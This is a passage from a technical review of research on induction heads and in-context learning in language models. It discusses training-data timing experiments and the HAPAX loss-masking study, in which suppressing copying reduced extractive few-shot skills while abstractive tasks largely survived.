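Chen and colleagues also found that the influential documents are spread evenly through training. To test whether documents from some stages work better than others, they replaced the influential documents from steps 1,400–1,500 in the smallest model's training, when the induction head was forming, with influential documents from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three sets worked and did clearly better than random documents.

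This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the timing matters a great deal. But the two experiments varied different things:

| | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The steps at which the model got extra training on induction tokens | The part of the corpus that the documents came from |
| What stayed the same | The order of the text | The steps at which the model trained on the documents |
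| Result | Early weighting delayed the heads, later weighting sped them up | Influential documents from every stage worked |

Chen and colleagues moved documents from different stages of training into the same stage. Their result shows that the documents are interchangeable, which is expected because the corpus was shuffled and documents at step 1,900 had no reason to differ from those at step 1,000. The result does not show whether the model would have learned equally well from the documents at another time.

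The results are therefore compatible, because a repetitive document can be useful wherever it comes from and still be more useful at some points in training than at others.

Chen and colleagues' other experiments are also consistent with a sensitive period, though they did not set out to test for one. They added documents to the smallest model's training at step 900, a little over halfway to the middle of the steep rise in its induction score, which lasted from step 1,200 to step 2,000. In Lee and colleagues' model, the windows that helped most were between 57% and 79% of the way to step 7,000, and the harmful ones were all in the first 21%. By this rough comparison, Chen and colleagues never tried the period in which Lee and colleagues found harm.

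They also found that natural documents helped more when spread between steps 900 and 1,400 than when all added at step 900. They suggest that spreading the documents disturbs training less. But spreading also moves most of them closer to when the head forms, so better timing could explain the same result. For generated text, spreading helped with small amounts but not large ones, which neither explanation clearly predicts.

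### Learning from 5% of the documents

In another run, Chen and colleagues randomly masked 95% of the documents in the window, so the model learned only from the rest. The induction score still rose. They conclude that no small set of documents triggers the transition, and that the model steadily accumulates what it needs until the head forms.

The first part of this conclusion is reasonable. Random masking does not change the proportion of repetitive documents, so the run does not show that the model can do without repetition. The run mostly resembles training with a smaller batch, about 51 documents per step instead of 1,024. According to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, with a batch that much smaller from the start of training, induction heads would take about three times as many steps to form, not twenty times as many. We should therefore expect some progress with 95% of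 the documents masked.

If steady accumulation meant that a head formed after the model had learned from a fixed number of tokens, masking 95% of the tokens should have nearly stopped its progress. The model could instead be accumulating updates, or hidden progress in the parts of the circuit, as in the toy model from the clamping experiments. Such a model can have a steady supply of useful data and still respond more to it at certain times, because each part improves faster once the others are partly in place.

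A direct test would add the same influential documents at several points in training, including the first few hundred steps, with several random seeds for each point. If there is a sensitive period, the documents should help most shortly before induction heads normally form. If adding them early delays head formation, and adding random documents at the same points does not, the harm that Lee and colleagues observed would be hard to attribute to chance.

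## 2025 to 2026: suppressing copying in a one-billion-parameter model

The re-weighting experiments changed when induction heads formed, but did not test whether a model with weaker induction heads can still answer "Cairo". Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran that test on a one-billion-parameter model in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), which they later extended and retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. If function-vector heads must first be induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt suggested, a model that barely learns to copy should also do badly on abstractive tasks.

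### Two methods that failed

Şahin and colleagues first tried to penalise the attention pattern of induction heads by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} \text{PM}_h.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $\text{PM}_h$ is the prefix-matching score of head $h$, $n$ is the number of heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One version of the penalty used scores measured on separate sequences of repeated random tokens. The model learned to avoid the prefix-matching pattern on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text. A second version used scores measured on the training text. The scores then fell on both ordinary text and random sequences, but the model could still repeat random sequences.

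In the sequence A B C … A, the penalty applies to attention from the second A to B, and the penalised model attended to C instead. This probably works because a previous-token head writes the identity of B into C's position, so a later head can copy B without attending to B itself. As a result, the model had a low prefix-matching score but still copied well.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, ran into a similar problem with a narrower penalty. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. One prompt gives "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". They continued training a model with 360 million parameters, adding a penalty when the ten heads that most favoured the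 copied answer attended to the "-um". Those heads' attention to it fell almost to zero, but the "-um" still influenced the model's choice more than "many" did, and the model never wrote the correct form.

Şahin and colleagues also reset induction heads. Whenever a head in a 160-million-parameter model passed a prefix-matching score of 0.3, they replaced its weights with random ones. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual, though some may have been only partly formed, since the count included heads scoring above 0.25. When they also reset the optimiser's running record of each head's recent gradients, training stalled and the scores of all heads rose. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this compensation in a model of the same size.

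In all of these runs, copying still helped the model predict the text. Şahin and colleagues concluded that they had to change the reward for copying rather than the heads.

### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It removes a token from the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the context. In symbols, the masked positions are

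$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j\,\}.$$

In the following sentence, with each word as one token, the masked words are in bold:

> Mrs Dursley smiled at Mr Dursley and Mrs **Dursley smiled** back at **Mr** Potter

The model still reads the bold words, but its predictions of them don't affect its weights. The second "Mrs" still counts toward the loss because "and Mrs" is a new pair. Longer repetitions don't need a separate rule, since every token after the first in a repeated phrase completes a repeated pair.

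Şahin and colleagues trained two models from the same random starting weights, one with the mask and one without. Both used the architecture and settings of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and were trained on text from the Pile. Training lasted 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, of which the mask removed 13.2 billion (31.7%).

Removing almost a third of the training signal could weaken a model in many ways, so a control run masked tokens at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The reduced training signal therefore explains almost none of the loss of copying, which depends instead on the choice of masked tokens.

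### The mask teaches the model to avoid copying

Masking removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. In the example sentence, "and", "back" and "Potter" all stay in the loss. Each follows a word that has occurred before, and copying what came after that word last time would wrongly give "smiled", "at" and "Dursley". Throughout the training data, the mask removes tokens that literal induction would predict correctly and keeps those it would get wrong.

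The best possible predictions under this loss are easy to write down. Let $p(v)$ be the true probability that token $v$ comes next, and let $S$ be the set of tokens that have already followed the current token in this context. A perfect HAPAX model would predict

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in S, \\[4pt] \dfrac{p(v)}{1 - \sum_{u \in S} p(u)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that after the second "Mrs", the true probability is 60% for "Dursley" and 10% for "Potter". "Dursley" is in $S$, so the perfect HAPAX model gives it 0% and raises "Potter" to $0.10/0.40$, or 25%.

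To predict like this, a model has to find the token that followed the current one earlier, which is the matching half of induction, and then lower that token's probability. HAPAX therefore favors keeping some prefix-matching heads but reversing their output.

Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the trained model, disabled each in turn on repeated random sequences, and checked whether the probability of the correct token fell or rose. Six of the ten had been lowering it, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. These anti-copying heads, similar to those Olsson and colleagues had seen in some of their larger models, do not count as induction heads.

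The HAPAX model's behaviour fits this too. Its accuracy at repeating passages of Wikipedia text fell over most of training. It also did better than the ordinary model when both continued 100 short passages. The ordinary model soon began repeating itself, and an automated judge rated 84% of its continuations as not fluent.

Discouraging copying is a stronger way to block induction than merely not rewarding copying. But it complicates the few-shot tests, because the answers in a few-shot prompt often repeat.

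### Fewer induction heads and worse extraction

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point. Most of their scores rose suddenly early in training and then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80%, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. At the end of training, the ten highest scores averaged 61% in the ordinary model and 40% in the HAPAX model.

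Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 28 extractive tasks, each with five worked examples in the prompt. In their February 2026 results, the models differed significantly on 24 tasks, and the HAPAX model was worse on 23 of these. Accuracy at picking the first of three listed words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, which is worse than guessing among the three. Accuracy at finding a person's name in a sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. A few tasks hardly changed, such as picking out the colour in a list of three words, where accuracy went from 63.4% to 60.2%.

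The size of these drops in performance is a little surprising, because the mask doesn't remove this kind of copying. In "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer "pen" has occurred before, but never after a colon, so in a training text it would still have counted toward the training loss. Either these tasks rely on mechanisms that the model normally learns from repeated pairs, or the model learned to avoid repeating words more generally than the mask required.

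A different intervention helps separate induction heads from the ability to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component at the output that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. Only 4 induction heads formed in the rest of the model, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. In models with 1.7 billion parameters and full attention, the component raised the score on the few-shot part of a long-document benchmark from 20.7 to 28.3. A model can therefore have few induction heads and still use examples well, provided it has another way to copy. This result offers little evidence about abstractive tasks, but it suggests that the HAPAX model's extractive losses come from the lack of copying rather than the lack of induction heads.

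### Abstractive tasks

The 34 abstractive tasks consist of 26 from Eric Todd and colleagues and 8 that translate single words into English. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Of the 22 tasks with a significant difference, the HAPAX model did better on 13.

Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the worked examples, where a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with examples that never contained the correct answer. The HAPAX model then averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The two models differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them.

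The table shows some of the individual accuracies from the February 2026 version, in percent.

| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Capitalise a whole word | 79.1 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 62.2 |
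| Musician to instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Athlete to sport | 22.0 | 27.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 |
| Sentiment of a review | 64.1 | 15.8 | 2.8 | 35.4 |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 18.4 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.9 |

The last three are the sentence-level tasks, in which the model reads a passage or question and answers with a label. The HAPAX model did much worse on all three in the standard test. Its average over the other 31 tasks is about 20%, slightly above the ordinary model's 19%, so these three account for its whole deficit.

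The HAPAX model may understand the passages as well as the ordinary model does. The sentiment task has two answers, positive and negative, and five examples will usually include both. A model that avoids repeating labels will then give neither, which would explain an accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary model's 18.4% on the common-sense questions is also no better than guessing among five options.

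Keeping the answer out of the examples removes an advantage for models that copy, but on tasks with few labels it creates one for models that avoid copying. If the correct label is "negative", all five examples must be labeled "positive", so a model that avoids the label it has seen will be right every time. On the common-sense questions, if the five letters are equally common, a model that guesses among those not used in the examples will be right about 59% of the time without using the question.

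The effect is clear in a larger pair of models. The 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% in the standard test to 86.7% when the answer was kept out of the examples. On the common-sense questions, it rose from 17.0% to 44.3%. Keeping the answer out makes the examples less representative, so a model that classified passages by their content would not be expected to improve this much.

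The best evidence comes from tasks with so many possible answers that keeping the correct one out of the prompt changes almost nothing, like the first four in the table. The HAPAX model was clearly better at capital cities, past tenses and plurals, but clearly worse at capitalising words. Avoidance can help here too, by stopping a model from answering "Athens" for Egypt, so the higher scores don't prove that the HAPAX model is better at the tasks themselves. But avoidance can't explain how the model gets to "Cairo", since ruling out two capitals leaves the rest of the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues' penalty, for example, shifted their model's preference between two given answers but did not enable it to produce the right one.

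The timing also counts against the idea that induction heads have to form before models can do abstractive tasks. In two later pairs of runs, the ordinary models' in-context scores peaked around step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens. When the answer was kept out of the prompt, abstractive accuracy stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 in both the ordinary and the HAPAX models, then rose in both. If strong induction heads were a necessary stage, the HAPAX models should have started improving later.

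### A stricter mask

Exact matching misses near-repetitions. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but the model represents them with similar vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). A model could still learn to copy from these near-repetitions.

Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model, Thresholded-HAPAX, whose mask also covers pairs in which both tokens resemble those of an earlier pair. The similarity threshold was 0.3, which on average treats a token's four nearest neighbours as equal to it. The mask removed 52.5% of all tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 89% lower than the ordinary model's, while the original HAPAX model's was 66% lower.

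Abstractive performance fell more this time. The stricter variant beat the ordinary model on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference in the standard test, and on 16 of 26 with the answer kept out. Scores fell from 62.0% to 34.6% on singular to plural and from 54.6% to 41.6% on past tenses, while capitals stayed at about 29%. Sentiment fell to zero in both tests.

Şahin and colleagues suggest that these losses occur because the stricter mask also removes a lot of useful training signal unrelated to copying. The losses could also mean that abstractive ability depends on copying and that the first mask had left just enough of it, but the pattern across tasks supports the first explanation. If the loss of copying were the cause, single-word translation should have suffered too. Instead, it improved in most languages, for example from 7.0% to 14.2% for Spanish and from 4.7% to 9.9%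 for Portuguese. Words in different languages usually fall below the similarity threshold, so the mask leaves more of the useful signal in place for translation.

They also point out that a merely undertrained model would not match the ordinary model at naming capitals while being nearly unable to copy. This reply is reasonable for capitals, but it doesn't explain the drop in performance on plurals and past tenses. They describe the variant as a stress test. It supports the claim that some abstractive abilities survive even when very little copying is left, which is narrower than the claim the original model supports.

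### The in-context score without copyable tokens

The ordinary model's in-context score rose suddenly, as in Olsson and colleagues' models. The HAPAX model's score stayed near zero and then became negative, meaning it predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. The 500th token more often completes a repeated pair, and the HAPAX model has learned to give such tokens a low probability. Its in-context score was thus negative even though it can name capitals from examples.

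Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completes a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model's score improved gradually over training instead of rising suddenly, and it did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

This is the most direct evidence that the in-context score mostly tracks copying, because it comes from a single ordinary model and only the choice of tokens differs. Earlier ablations had also suggested this. In the models that Kapl and colleagues built by copying or reusing layers, induction heads even became more important than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text.

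The recomputed score is biased, however, because choosing tokens that do not complete a repeated pair selects the cases where copying fails. A model that has just learned to copy gets worse at predicting these tokens, as when the models of 2022 began to expect "Dursley" where the text said "Potter". The model has more opportunities to make this mistake at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the mistake lowers the score just when induction heads form and could hide a simultaneous improvement of some other kind. Selecting positions where the *current* token is new to the text would be cleaner, because literal induction can't copy anything there and the selection doesn't depend on the next token.

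The same bias affects the HAPAX model's loss on tokens that don't complete a repeated pair, which was lower than the ordinary model's at both the 50th and the 500th position. A model trained with the mask has learned to treat completions of repeated pairs as impossible, which helps whenever they don't occur. In the "Mrs" example, raising "Potter" from 10% to 25% lowers the loss on that word by 0.92 nats, although the model has learned nothing new from the context. The February version instead presents the lower loss as a sign of better use of context.

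### Function-vector heads and previous-token heads

Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues identified them with Yin and Steinhardt's method, and disabling them reduced abstractive accuracy more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. These results meet two of the conditions for refuting the developmental hypothesis, because the heads form and the model relies on them instead of replacing them with another mechanism.

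Previous-token heads also remained. There is no reason to expect the mask to remove them, because models also use them for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens. Keeping them avoids one kind of unintended damage, but it means the experiment can't rule out that induction heads and function-vector heads both depend on previous-token heads.

Ablations suggest that such a dependence exists in the ordinary model, where disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. The HAPAX model lost less accuracy, and the stricter variant lost the least. Şahin and colleagues take this to mean that the masked models spread in-context learning over more components. If so, the masked models may do the same tasks somewhat differently, and their success shows only that a model can do these tasks without strong induction heads, which leaves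 open whether the ordinary model does.

### How much induction was left

The experiment's main weakness is that HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it. By the end of training, the model still completed repeated random sequences about a third as often as the ordinary model. One head in the middle of its network gave nearly all of its attention to the position that prefix matching predicts. The remaining induction may be enough for function-vector heads.

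Şahin and colleagues reply that some prefix matching may appear without any training pressure to copy. To test this, they trained the ordinary model to step 5,000 and recorded the output of the layer containing its first strong previous-token head. They then inserted that output into the same model before training. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though the heads in later layers still had random weights. The three heads that responded most were among the top five prefix-matching heads of the fully trained ordinary model, and two of the HAPAX model's top three also responded.

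This suggests that chance in the starting weights helps determine which heads become prefix-matching heads. Chance doesn't explain their final strength, because 0.122 is far below a score near 1. Training must have strengthened at least one of these heads, and the pressure to avoid copying is one possible reason. That pressure would explain the attention pattern, but not why the model still copies random tokens a third as often as usual.

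Part of the answer may be that the mask leaves some useful copying in the loss. In "the big dog … the small dog", the second "dog" still counts towards the loss because it completes a new pair, "small dog". A head could predict it by attending to the token two places after the earlier "the", which requires much the same circuitry as an induction head. Results from the penalised models had already shown that a copying circuit can shift its attention by one position.

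The HAPAX model also developed heads that copy by meaning, about as strongly as the ordinary model did. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that these heads copy whole words as units of meaning and handle tasks such as translation. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

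This doesn't weaken the conclusion about literal copying, which Yin and Steinhardt's induction scores are based on. But Olsson and colleagues also had in mind looser circuits that match and copy similar things, and HAPAX leaves much of the training signal for those intact. Even the stricter mask leaves most of that signal in place when the match is between languages. The good translation scores are therefore evidence that translation doesn't need token-by-token copying, but not that it can do without the looser kind.

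### Other seeds and a larger model

The main comparison uses two models with the same random seed, so the significance tests show that these two models differ, but not that another pair would differ in the same way. Şahin and colleagues later trained two more pairs with different seeds for 18,000 steps each. They used different hardware and a different numerical precision, so these pairs are not exact replications.

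The main patterns recurred. In the ordinary models, 8 and 9 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80%, compared with 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. The ordinary models' in-context scores rose to about 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, while the HAPAX models' scores stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then turned negative.

They also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX model was significantly worse on all 28 extractive tasks. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the abstractive tasks.

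| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 25.1 | 30.0 | 23.2 | 34.8 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 36.1 | 41.8 | 36.1 | 41.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 21.4 | 24.9 | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| Translation (8) | 9.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 41.2 | 23.2 | 12.7 | 55.6 |
| All (34) | 23.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

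At this size, the HAPAX model was ahead even in the standard test. Its lead on word forms and translation is the most informative, since keeping the answer out barely changes those scores. The largest reversal between the two tests is again in the sentence-level tasks, which raise the HAPAX model's overall average by about 2.5 points when the answer is kept out.
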